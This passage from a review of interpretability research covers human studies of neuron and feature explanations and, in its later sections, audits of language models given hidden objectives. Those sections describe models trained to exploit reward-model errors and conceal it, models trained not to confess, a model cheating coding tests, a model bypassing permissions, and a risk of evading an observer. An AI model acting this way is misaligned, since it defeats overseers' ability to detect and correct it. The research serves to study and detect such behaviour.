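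Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion about neurons in two other networks, ResNet50 and VGG16, in a much larger study. The 2026 version of their paper, *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, reports three experiments with 481 participants. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine contrasting images, then chose which of two new images matched the first set. The units were neurons for some participants and "dictionary elements" for others. Dictionary elements are directions that an algorithm learned from the activations, much as an SAE learns features. Participants did better with the dictionary elements, especially in deeper layers.

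To measure how far each dictionary element d was spread over a layer's p neurons, Colin and colleagues used the score

alignment = (√p − ‖d‖₁/‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1)

where ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the element's entries, none of which is negative, and ‖d‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. With four neurons, an element that uses only one of them scores 1, an element that uses two equally scores 0.59, and one that uses all four equally scores 0. ResNet50's elements were more spread out than VGG16's. ResNet50 was also the easier network to interpret, but only when participants saw dictionary elements. A team that compared the two networks by their neurons would have missed this.

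These results don't contradict Cammarata's view that most neurons have one main function. A neuron that responds to V shapes could fail this test because nine pictures of cats and cars don't make the V obvious. But a meaning that is hard to see is little help to someone trying to use the neuron.

Both experiments measured only recognition, and no participant had to explain, predict or correct a classifier's output. Colin and colleagues also took each neuron's examples from the 150 images that activated it most, so a participant who recognised the pattern might still misjudge the neuron's weaker responses.

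People can also rate descriptions of neurons too generously. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025), 100 people from an online recruitment platform rated explanations of 60 neurons. Some gave "bird" high marks for precision even though most of the images showed only heads or only wings. An engineer who relied on that label might expect the neuron to respond to any part of a bird.

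Explanations also become much less useful in practice when they use more than 32 concepts, according to human studies in *Overlooked Factors in Concept Based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, 2023). Existing methods used hundreds or thousands. Even the 42 components that cover most of one AlexNet layer would exceed this limit, so an explanation of a single mistake has to select a few units.

### From a mistake to a few neurons

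Ju, Park and Lee (2023), in *NeuroInspect*, select neurons by asking what would have to change for the classifier to get an image right. They work with the neurons just before the class scores, in four steps:

1. For each misclassified image, find a small change to the activations that produces the correct class.
2. Take the five neurons that rank highest for each image, and count how often each one appears across all the mistakes in a class.
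3. Generate pictures of what the most frequent neurons respond to, and have a person pick out those that are irrelevant to the class.
4. Retrain the final layer so that those neurons have less influence on the class.

If a is the list of activations and ω the change to it, step 1 minimises

error(a + ω) + 0.1·‖ω‖₁ + 0.01·‖ω‖₂

The first penalty pushes most entries of ω to zero, which keeps the list of neurons short. A positive entry means the neuron was not active enough for the correct class, and a negative one means it was too active. However, as the decimal repairs showed, a change that would correct the answer does not necessarily reverse the cause of the error.

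Class probabilities depend only on differences between scores, and step 4 relies on this. If a water neuron has an activation of 2, a weight of 1.5 for "waterbird" and a weight of 0.5 for "landbird", it adds 3 to the first score and 1 to the second, which multiplies the odds of "waterbird" by e², or about 7.4. If both weights were 1, the neuron would add 2 to each score and leave the odds unchanged. Ju and colleagues therefore push a neuron's weights for different classes closer together instead of pushing one weight to zero. In five tests with planted shortcuts, such as a chair in every training picture of a dog, this raised accuracy by 3 to 23 percentage points. Shrinking the neurons' contributions to the class lowered accuracy in three of the five tests.

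The gains were smaller on a standard test in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. Accuracy for the worst group rose from 66.0% to 68.4%, or to 72.4% when Ju and colleagues kept the version of the model that was most accurate on its worst class. DISC, a method that uses an extra collection of concept images, reached 83.6%.

On a collection of 102 kinds of flower, the pictures revealed a neuron that responded to a watermark in the sweet pea photographs. After NeuroInspect's repair, accuracy in the worst class rose from 33.3% to 58.3%, while overall accuracy fell by 0.4 points. Giving rare classes more weight in training, a common remedy, did not improve accuracy in that class. On a collection of food photographs, the same remedy achieved about two-thirds of NeuroInspect's gain in the worst class and slightly raised overall accuracy, whereas NeuroInspect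 lowered it.

Ju and colleagues themselves chose the neurons in these experiments, and their human study tested only the generated pictures. Twenty lay people and eight computer vision practitioners saw three pictures of the same neuron, each made by a different method, and chose the one they found easiest to understand. The practitioners chose NeuroInspect's picture 80% of the time, while the lay people chose it 43% of the time, barely more often than a simpler version's (40%).

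A clear picture may misrepresent what activates a neuron. NeuroInspect uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to make its pictures look more like the class. For a class described as "cornet, horn, trumpet, trump", this could add Donald Trump's face. Ju and colleagues reduce the problem by masking areas that do not activate the neuron. However, nobody tested whether practitioners given these pictures found the causes of mistakes more often than practitioners without them.

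### Practitioners looking for planted bugs

Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, gave practitioners a classifier of ten bird species to debug. The researchers had chosen its training images to create faults. For example, every Gila woodpecker in the images appeared with a cactus. Every pine grosbeak was a red male, so the model mistook the yellow females for goldfinches.

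The 18 participants had an hour each. Their interface showed heat maps of the pixels that influenced an answer, written concepts such as "cactus" or "red crown", and statistics on how often each concept went with a correct answer. It did not show neurons. Crowd workers had produced the concepts by describing what the heat maps highlighted. Participants earned one point for each bug they identified with a suitable correction, and half a point for each bug they identified without one.

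About two-thirds of the participants succeeded, and the average was 3.5 bugs. Some proposed specific remedies. Five suggested adding classes, such as separate ones for male and female grosbeaks. Participants with little experience in computer vision often did not know where to start, but a few hints about how others had used the tool were enough to help them. Three very experienced participants found fewer than two bugs because looking at the model's features did not fit the way they debug. Balayn and colleagues left these three out of their charts.

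Participants mostly overlooked cases where the model was right for the wrong reason. They started from misclassified images, and few asked whether the model relied on the cactus when it classified woodpeckers correctly. This is a serious gap because such a fault may stay hidden until someone uses the model on a photo of a woodpecker without a cactus.

The explanations also led participants to make new errors. One participant saw a few images, concluded that the model relied too much on colour, and then kept finding confirmation without checking which colours or species were affected. Others assumed that whatever the heat map highlighted in a correctly classified image was a good reason for the answer.

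Balayn and colleagues had no group working without explanations, so the study can't show how many bugs participants would have found from the photographs and error rates alone. They also discussed four particular faults with every participant, which probably raised the number of bugs found. Participants only proposed corrections, so nobody knows how many would have worked.

### Eight experts with a slider

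*From Attribution to Action* (Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) let practitioners intervene in the model themselves, whereas the researchers did the repair in *NeuroInspect* and participants in the bird study could not intervene. Eight machine learning researchers and engineers each spent about 40 minutes debugging CLIP, and seven of them had never used steering before. In the first task, CLIP gave "zebra" a 72% probability for a picture of a banana because text on the picture overrode what it showed. In the second, replacing a man with a woman made CLIP predict lower-status jobs.

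The interface listed SAE features by their attribution, along with a written description and images that activated each one. At first, participants could only look. Seven scanned the images and descriptions for suspicious features, and four of those worked down from the highest attribution. Then they got a slider that changed a feature's activation a to

a′ = a(1 + m)

with m between −1 and 1, so the slider could switch a feature off or double it.

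Six participants stated a hypothesis before they moved the slider. One predicted that weakening a certain feature would change the answer to "CEO", and it did. Seven participants tested features by suppressing them, and only two by strengthening them. Labarta and colleagues suspect that their ranking encouraged suppression, because it listed the features that contributed most to the wrong answer first.

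All eight participants corrected both faults, after an average of 2.1 attempts on the first task and 1.5 on the second. But not all understood what they had corrected. One succeeded on the fourth attempt without realising that text was the problem or knowing which feature responded to it. Another strengthened features for bananas and cities until CLIP output "Banana" and "Berlin", without changing how CLIP responded to the text.

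Most participants judged the evidence sensibly. Before they had the slider, two expressed strong trust in the explanations because these matched what they saw. Afterwards, six based their trust on how the model responded. Five pointed out limits to their causal conclusions without being asked, including one who called a successful suppression "a proof for the hypothesis".

They also named risks. Three worried that changing one feature would affect others, and three worried that correcting the model's output for one image would not correct it for similar images. Two thought strong changes could damage the model's general performance. One participant proposed a score for how much each local correction harmed the model overall, and another considered the method too uncertain for medical use.

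Only one of the eight participants understood that the slider multiplies a feature's activation. Several thought it adjusted the model's weights. This misunderstanding can lead to a wrong diagnosis. A feature with an activation of 0 stays at 0 wherever the slider is set, so a user who tries to add a missing feature will see no change and may conclude that the feature doesn't matter.

The perfect success rate reflects how easy the tasks were. Both faults were visible in the pictures, and an engineer could have tested for the first by covering the text and running CLIP again. One participant asked for a problem that people could not work out on their own. The tasks also came in a fixed order, so practice may explain the improvement on the second. Even for faults this easy, eight successes out of eight are compatible with a true success rate as low as 69%, by the formula applied earlier to Sandoval's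 trials.

### Accurate explanations and poor decisions

An accurate explanation can still fail to improve a decision. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. For each model, participants saw photographs, the predicted breeds and heat maps of influential pixels, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend selling the model.

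One model was normal and the others had faults, including one that had learned to rely on the background. The table gives the median ratings for three ways of making heat maps:

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants rejected the mislabelled model more clearly, but mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. Most said that the heat map for the model that relied on the background did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended selling that model. With Integrated Gradients, the median rating for that model was the same as for the normal model.

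In a separate test on birds and dogs, heat maps correctly highlighted a misleading background, so the difficulty was in acting on the problem after seeing it. The study had no group without heat maps, so it can't show whether the heat maps made participants more confident. Adebayo and colleagues also note that people who can't judge the predictions themselves might rely more on the explanations.

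Other heat maps would have misled even a careful tester. Adebayo and colleagues ruined a trained network's predictions by replacing the weights in its upper layers with random ones, yet several methods, including Guided Backpropagation, still produced nearly the same heat maps. A heat map that highlights the dog can't be evidence of good reasoning if a broken model produces it too.

### Letting radiologists name the neurons

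Some of these difficulties might be smaller if experts described neurons in their own terms. Lu and Perer (2022), in *An Interactive Interpretability System for Breast Cancer Screening with Deep Learning*, designed an interface for this. A radiologist draws around a suspicious area on a mammogram, and the program looks for neurons that are active in the same place. It measures the overlap as

overlap = area in both regions / area in either region

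and highlights neurons that score above 0.2. The radiologist can then look at other images that activate those neurons and name them as a group. An earlier system required radiologists to label the neurons before using the model, whereas here the labels build up during normal work.

The threshold is low. If the radiologist marks 100 squares of a grid and a neuron is active in 60, an overlap of 30 squares gives 30/130 = 0.23, which passes. The program also searches for neurons that overlap with the marked area, and among hundreds of neurons some will do so by chance. A radiologist who expects the model to look at the right tissue may find such a neuron and feel reassured, much like the participant who saw colour bias everywhere. Checking the neuron's other images partly guards against this.

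The program then uses the names to produce a report, with bars showing each named group's activation and position. The bars do not show how much each group contributed to the model's classification, so a group named "mass" could be highly active on an image that the model classified as suspicious for some other reason. Lu and Perer acknowledge that their system lacks extensive evaluation, and there is no evidence yet that it helps radiologists.

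### Why few of these tools reach practice

Practitioners have to choose tools that they can run with the access, time and skills they have. The needs differ a lot:

| Tool | Access to the model | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the image and run the model again | outputs only | making the edits |
| Written concepts, as in the bird study | weights | paying people to describe heat maps |
| NeuroInspect | weights and training data | generating and inspecting pictures |
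| Steering with SAE features | internal activations | training an SAE, or finding a suitable one |
| Neurons named by experts | internal activations | experts' time |

A company that uses a model through an online service usually can't access its weights. Orgad and colleagues note that people often justify interpretability by the risks of the most powerful models, yet the owners of those models tend to keep the weights private. Practitioners who do have the weights still need to understand the model's internals and learn specialised software, and that effort is hard to justify when a simpler method might work.

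Habit also affects which tools people use. None of the practitioners whom Balayn and colleagues interviewed while designing their tool used automatic debugging methods. In the bird study, most of the experienced participants stayed with the heat maps they already knew, while less experienced ones tried more of the alternatives. In the CLIP study, seven of the eight participants valued the example images, but four found the written descriptions confusing. A new tool may therefore do better if it starts with pictures.

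Researchers have little incentive to solve these problems. According to Orgad and colleagues, a paper can be accepted for a new method alone, while reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as mere engineering. Even at a 2025 workshop on making interpretability actionable, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who found them insufficiently actionable. Orgad and colleagues want researchers to test whether explanations improve people's decisions.

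Such tests need more participants than most of these studies had. Suppose half of practitioners can find a hidden fault by editing images, and 70% can find it if they also have a neuron tool. Researchers would need about 93 practitioners in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* notes that suitable participants are scarce, because explanations of neurons are meant for people who build or analyse models.

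Researchers could use fewer participants if each one debugged several models, some with the tool and some without, in random order. The faults should be impossible to spot in a single image. Participants should also have to correct the model on images they haven't seen, since a slider setting that fixes one banana misclassified as a zebra may not fix the next image.

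## Do readings of a model's inside help an investigator?

Trials with human practitioners need many suitable people, and each person can investigate a given model only once, because afterwards they know the answer. AI agents avoid both problems. Researchers can start hundreds of identical agents, give some a tool, and compare the two groups. The difference in success rates is the tool's uplift. If agents solve 35% of cases without a tool and 45% with it, the uplift is 10 percentage points.

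To measure how much readings of a model's internals help an investigator, researchers have to know the right answer. They can plant a behaviour in a model and see whether an investigator finds it, or they can take a behaviour that nobody planted and establish its causes by experiment. Tools that read a model's internals have done better on planted behaviours than on natural ones.

### An auditing game with four teams

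Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game in which one group of researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective and four other teams tried to find it. Developers train chatbots partly to get high scores from a reward model, a second model that imitates human judgement. The first group invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as overrating any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught Haiku about all 52 and trained it to exploit 47. Haiku also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. The group also trained it never to reveal this aim.

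Three of the four teams worked out the objective and identified the 52 errors. Their key step was finding the small part of the training data that described the errors. The fourth team had no access to the training data and failed.

The best team needed only 90 minutes of one researcher's time. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active SAE features until they found one for reward-model errors. Anthropic used features because it considered neurons too hard to interpret. Anthropic also searched the training data for text similar to the same sentence, and this found the important documents equally well. The team's success is therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed that SAE features can extract knowledge a model is hiding.

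The features had a clearer advantage when the auditor started from a symptom, such as the model putting chocolate in an omelette. Searching the training data for similar text finds only more recipes. But features for reward-model errors were active while the model wrote the recipe, which gave the auditor a lead, and switching them on and off showed that they were causing the model to add chocolate. Even so, Anthropic concluded that its work didn't show whether interpretability helps audits in practice, and four teams with different kinds of access are too few to compare tools.

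In July 2025, Anthropic had AI agents play the same game. A single agent won 13% of the time and tended to fixate on early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the win rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and searches of the training data were both key to winning. However, Anthropic had used this game to develop the agents, so they may do worse on other models.

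### Tools that describe activations in words

An investigator who browses features has to interpret a long list of short labels. Two newer tools produce sentences instead. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, add an activation vector v from the model under study to the oracle's own residual stream h:

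h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The double bars stand for a vector's length. If h has length 10 and v has length 200, v shrinks to length 10 before it is added, so that it doesn't overwhelm the oracle's own activations. The investigator then asks a question in ordinary language, such as whether the text expresses a positive sentiment. The oracles learned from about a million examples, including questions about hidden instructions and exercises in guessing the words before or after an activation.

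Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that give hints about a secret word but never say it. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used a model's internals. When the task was to find a secret instruction that the model had received in coded form, the figures were 59% and 52%.

An oracle gives its answers without any measure of confidence. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*, compared five ways of estimating that confidence on the secret-word task. Having the oracle score each possible answer worked best when the auditor could list the answers in advance, which an auditor looking for an unknown fault cannot do.

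A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) doesn't need a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a model to turn an activation h into a written description, and another copy to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training minimises

‖h − rebuilt h‖²

The finished NLAs accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in activations. But this objective rewards descriptions that are good enough to rebuild the activation, even if some of their statements are false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions often had the right theme but wrong details. Given a text about a historical dynasty, for example, an NLA might name a king the text never mentions. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) therefore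 uses two tests. One measures how well the description supports predictions when the original text is hidden, and the other checks whether the original text supports the description's claims.

NLAs helped researchers trace a real fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes replied in Russian to messages written in English. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the user's first language being Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. In an automated version of the 2025 auditing game, agents with an NLA found the root cause more often than agents with other tools, and could do so without the training data.

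### AuditBench

The auditing game involved one model with one hidden objective, so a tool may have done well only because it suited that model. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to compare tools more broadly. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They implanted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one of which worked better. The 56 models cover every combination of behaviour, implanting method and training against confession.

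The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the model under study, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them matched the hidden behaviour. Each configuration had 896 runs, 16 per model.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
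| Text completion, user simulation or prefilling, with the agent writing the prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Text completion, with another model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| User simulation, with another model writing many prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with another model writing many prompts | 51.6% |
| Results from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all prompt the model from outside. Text completion gives the model plain text to continue, without the usual chat format. User simulation has the model write the user's message instead of the reply, and prefilling supplies the first words of the reply. All three can reveal information that the model has learned to leave out of normal replies, but they helped only when a second model supplied a wide range of prompts.

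The five internal tools were SAEs, activation oracles, the logit lens and two kinds of steering. They helped mainly on the easiest models, which had learned the behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confessing. On these models, the average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% with an internal tool. Among models that had learned from conversations and received the same weaker training, the rate stayed at about 34%. On models with the stronger training against confessing, internal tools lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

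On the hardest models, no tool of any kind raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points, or about five extra successes in 224 runs, which could easily be due to chance. Nobody knows which of these kinds of training best resembles how a real fault would arise, so an auditor can't assume a tool will do as well as it did on the easiest models.

Averages also hide some large effects. One of the easier models was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The agent discovered this in one of 16 runs with chat alone, and in eight when SAE features about AI governance and regulation guided its questions. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two outside prompting tools.

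### Accurate evidence and wrong verdicts

Tools that produced accurate evidence in separate tests often failed to improve the agent's verdict. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and describe three reasons for it.

Agents often didn't use the tools they had. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it. Misleading evidence also distracted agents. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and agents spent time investigating these.

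Agents also struggled to get from good evidence to the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The SAE showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong clue. But the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding instead of checking for this kind of cheating. They had the same trouble with evidence from outside the model. Petri's summaries described another model's growing enthusiasm during a conversation, but agents mistook it for flattery.

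More capable agents may do better. In a blog post about the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues warn that testing a tool on its own can give a misleading idea of how useful it is. The benchmark's measure is also lenient, since a run can count as successful even if nine of its ten guesses are wrong. Someone who had to sign an audit report would still need to test all ten guesses.

### When the model can explain itself

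A tool that reads a model's internals may appear useful only because nobody asked the model the right question. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by training 720 versions of Gemma 2 2B to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule, which depended on one to four of the ten fields in each input. Some versions learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned no explanation, and some learned to give a confident explanation based on irrelevant fields. An agent saw ten inputs with the model's answers, plus the output of one tool, and had to predict the model's answers to 90 other inputs.

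When the model explained itself truthfully, asking for its reasons worked at least as well as any internal tool. When its explanation was missing or false, gradient-based attribution raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points, with RelP doing best. The logit lens, SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

Zhong and colleagues found that attribution scores tended to follow the fields that affected the decision. The other readings mostly reflected which fields were in the prompt and what values they had. If a prompt includes a user's trust score but the rule ignores it, features for trust may still be active because the model processes the score anyway. Neuron A in the opening example also had a high activation but little influence on the output.

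The paper also proves a limit on how much any tool can help. If I is the amount of information that the tool adds about the model's answer, measured in nats, then

gain in best possible accuracy ≤ √(I/2)

The quantity *I* measures only what the investigator couldn't already learn from the examples, the model's explanation and the new input. For a gain of 5 percentage points, *I* has to be at least 2 × 0.05² = 0.005. If a tool only repeats what is already in the transcript, *I* is 0 and even a perfect investigator gains nothing from it.

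### An error that nobody planted

In August 2026, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested internal tools on behaviours that arose naturally. In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min), which computes

floor(random × max) + min

where "random" is at least 0 and less than 1, and "floor" rounds down. For randomNum(10, 2), the first part gives a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result is between 2 and 11. Gemma said it was between 2 and 9.

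The researchers found this error and its cause with a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which works in four steps:

1. **Sample.** The model under study answers each of several thousand prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations.
2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 looks for unexpected behaviour and writes a yes-or-no question that defines it.
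3. **Investigate.** An agent edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways and collects 30 new answers for each. Another model applies the yes-or-no question to every answer.
4. **Verify.** A judge model rates how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

Gemma made the error in 26 of 30 answers. After the agent renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the error in only one of 30. Other edits narrowed down the cause:

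| Change to the prompt | Answers with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| "max" and "min" become "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Only "min" becomes "offset" | 7% |
| Only "max" becomes "a" | 17% |
| "max" and "min" become "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| A comment explains what the two parameters do | 73% |
| The user asks for bugs in the function | 43% |
| The function appears without the rest of the script | 93% |

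Together, the two parameter names suggest the limits of a range, and this apparently influences Gemma more than the arithmetic does. A programmer can check this explanation and act on it by renaming the parameters, without knowing anything about Gemma's internals. An investigation like this costs about $1.90 in fees for the Claude models, plus the cost of running the model under study.

CHIVE's written explanations can still be wrong in places. Its report on this case rejects the idea that Gemma avoids pointing out a bug to stay helpful, even though asking Gemma to point out bugs halved the error rate. Karvonen and colleagues therefore rely only on the measured rates and don't treat the explanations as ground truth.

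### Turning experiments into a test

Karvonen and colleagues turn each experiment into a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They label the claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points, label it false if it was at most 15, and leave it out if it was in between. Renaming both parameters changed the rate by 83 points, so that claim is true. Removing the rest of the script changed it by about 7 points, so that claim is false. Asking for bugs changed it by about 44 points, so that claim is left out.

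The wide gap between the two thresholds guards against chance. With 30 answers before an edit and 30 after, the standard error of the difference is at most √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or about 13 points. An edit with no effect will almost never appear to change the rate by 50 points.

The false claims are hard to dismiss, because each comes from an edit the investigating agent thought worth trying. The researchers had 1,294 claims about Gemma after removing claims with vague causes, results that didn't reproduce, and edits that changed several things at once.

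A predictor agent then read the original conversation and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. Some predictors could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE. Each NLA or SAE call covered up to 32 tokens. The predictors could not edit the prompt or steer the model, because that would be running the experiment, or something close to it, instead of predicting its result.

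### No gain over reading the transcript

None of the three tools improved on reading the transcript alone. The table gives each predictor's AUROC on the Gemma claims:

| Information available | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With NLA | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With SAE | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

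Most of the differences are small, but the NLA and SAE made Gemini's predictions clearly worse.

From the transcript alone, Opus was right on 73% of the true claims and 74% of the false ones. With the NLA, it was right on 63% of the true claims and 81% of the false ones. Overall accuracy, weighted by the number of claims of each kind, fell by about two points. The NLA mostly made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect.

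To try to get a better result, Karvonen and colleagues allowed more tool calls, returned readings for more tokens, and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the prompts and settings. They also repeated the test with Qwen3-8B as the model under study, and again with the excluded claims put back. No version gave the predictors any uplift.

They suggest that similar tools had succeeded on planted behaviours because these often activate a concept that has no obvious place in the conversation. If a model is secretly hinting at the word "tree", an investigator may find "tree" in its activations although nobody has mentioned trees. With randomNum, the cause is visible in the prompt, alongside many other things that could have caused the error, and the investigator has to work out which of them did.

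### The cause and the effect, but not the link

The tools' outputs almost always described both the part of the prompt that the edit changed and the behaviour, but they hardly ever stated that the first caused the second. Karvonen and colleagues had a judge model read the NLA descriptions for 479 true claims, and it found an explicit statement of the causal link for only three, or 0.6%. Using descriptions of every token in the conversation, instead of just those the predictor had chosen, raised this to 1.2%.

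Weaker hints were more common. The judge found at least one for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. These hints alone predicted whether a claim was true with an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for the transcript-only predictor on the same claims. Adding the hints to that predictor raised its AUROC by only 0.001, so in terms of the limit in *Pando*, they added almost no new information.

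A reasonable reading can still mislead. In one conversation, a user asked what goals people set on Twitch, a streaming site, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The NLA's descriptions were about giving examples of famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor concluded that changing the default setting wouldn't matter. But changing it stopped Gemma from choosing "xqc".

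In another case, the NLA's descriptions led the predictor to correct its answer. Gemma had wrongly explained a piece of code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. From the transcript, the predictor guessed that the surrounding code had caused the mistake. The NLA's descriptions repeatedly mentioned compiler optimisation but never the surrounding code, which suggested a memorised association, so the predictor changed its answer. The new answer was right, since Gemma gave the same explanation when given that piece of code alone.

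CHIVE tested tools that read features or whole activations, not single neurons, so its discouraging result doesn't rule out that neurons would help. But a typical neuron label describes what makes the neuron active, so it would probably leave out the same link. Attribution and circuit tracing estimate links between parts, but CHIVE tested neither. In *Pando*, attribution helped a little and circuit tracing didn't help.

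### Causal claims in system cards

Anyone who can run Gemma can check whether a claim is true by editing the prompt, without an NLA. CHIVE's test is a stand-in for questions that are harder to check, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested. The behaviours in the study are also fairly simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories. A model that deliberately fools a grader may have clearer internal representations of what it is doing. The predictors had read-only access, so the results don't cover steering or activation patching, which gave the best evidence in the Dallas example. No one knows how high a perfect predictor could score without running the experiments.

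Defenders of these tools often say they are better for coming up with hypotheses than for testing them. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which an NLA had suggested the cause of a behaviour. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses at the cause. In every case, each model had the published cause among its first three guesses at least 60% of the time. For the Russian replies, Claude Opus 4.1 put the faulty training data first in nine of ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in three. The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. Still, if a model can guess the cause from the behaviour, finding out which guess is right is the harder job.

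This matters for system cards, the reports that developers publish on a new model's abilities and risks. In a blog post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues quote a recent card: "the model viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". This is reassuring only if the model would have respected its permissions had it viewed the bypass as illegitimate. Though worded as a description of what the model believed, the statement suggests that the belief affected what the model did, and a reading alone can't establish that.

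Anthropic uses readings of its models' internals in its system cards. Karvonen and colleagues, three of whom work there, advise treating causal claims based on these readings as suggestive evidence only. They recommend that developers test such claims where possible by changing the prompt or the activations, and that they separate what the tool revealed from what a reader could already see in the transcript. A developer could still report that a concept such as concealment was active, which may be worth knowing even if nobody can show that it caused anything.

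### An observer with the same weights

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), a later study, reports better results from a different kind of internal access. It adds a role called the observer to Qwen3.6-27B, and the observer answers questions about the model's ordinary assistant role. Both roles use the same weights, so the observer can draw on the computation that produced the assistant's reply. In training, the observer learned to predict what the assistant would do and to describe what it had done, with the assistant's actual replies as the reference.

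The study tested the observer on five kinds of behaviour that it had not specifically trained for:

- changing an ethical judgement to agree with the user
- giving a false answer because the question came with a harmful purpose
- cheating on a coding task
- falsely claiming to be human or to have run code
- shifting a numerical estimate because a donation depended on it

| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
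| Observer | 0.907 |
| Same training applied to the assistant role | 0.877 |
| Training the assistant to be honest | 0.864 |
| Transcript monitoring by GLM-5.3, a larger model | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the assistant afterwards | 0.776 |
| Inkling-Small, trained on the observer's data | 0.684 |
| Nemotron 3 Super, trained on the observer's data | 0.647 |

The observer gained most on the tests of whether the assistant agrees with the user and whether it shifts an estimate. Both tests, much like CHIVE, measure how well the observer can tell how the assistant's answer would have changed if the prompt had been different. An observer with access to the model's internals can therefore do better than a strong transcript reader on some questions of this kind.

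It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the shared weights. The study points out that Inkling-Small and Nemotron learned from the same data and did much worse. But they also did much worse than GLM-5.3, which had no such training and saw only the transcript. Lack of access to Qwen's weights can't explain that gap, so something else must have held them back. Karvonen and colleagues found no advantage for shared weights in a similar comparison. When they trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict the effects of prompt edits, each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as its own.

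The observer's lead also disappeared when the methods reasoned before stating a probability. The observer then scored 0.823 and GLM-5.3 scored 0.822. The study suggests that stated probabilities are too coarse to keep all the information in the observer's immediate answer, but it didn't test this.

Activation oracles beat the observer on a different task, predicting features of a reply before the assistant had written it. The oracle was right 71% of the time, compared with 63% for the observer and 48% for GLM-5.3. Reading activations may be more useful here because the transcript doesn't yet contain the reply, whereas someone explaining an output already has it.

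The tests covered one model, which answered without visible reasoning, and scored only choices between fixed answers. The cheating test had just 40 examples. The study didn't check whether explanations the observer wrote in its own words were accurate, and its score doesn't identify a neuron, a feature or a cause. A developer could use the observer to pick out conversations for review, as Basu and colleagues proposed for their triage probe, and then edit the prompts to find out why the assistant behaved as it did. The study advises against training the assistant on the observer's reports, because the assistant might learn to evade the observer.

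## Explaining a credit refusal to the person refused

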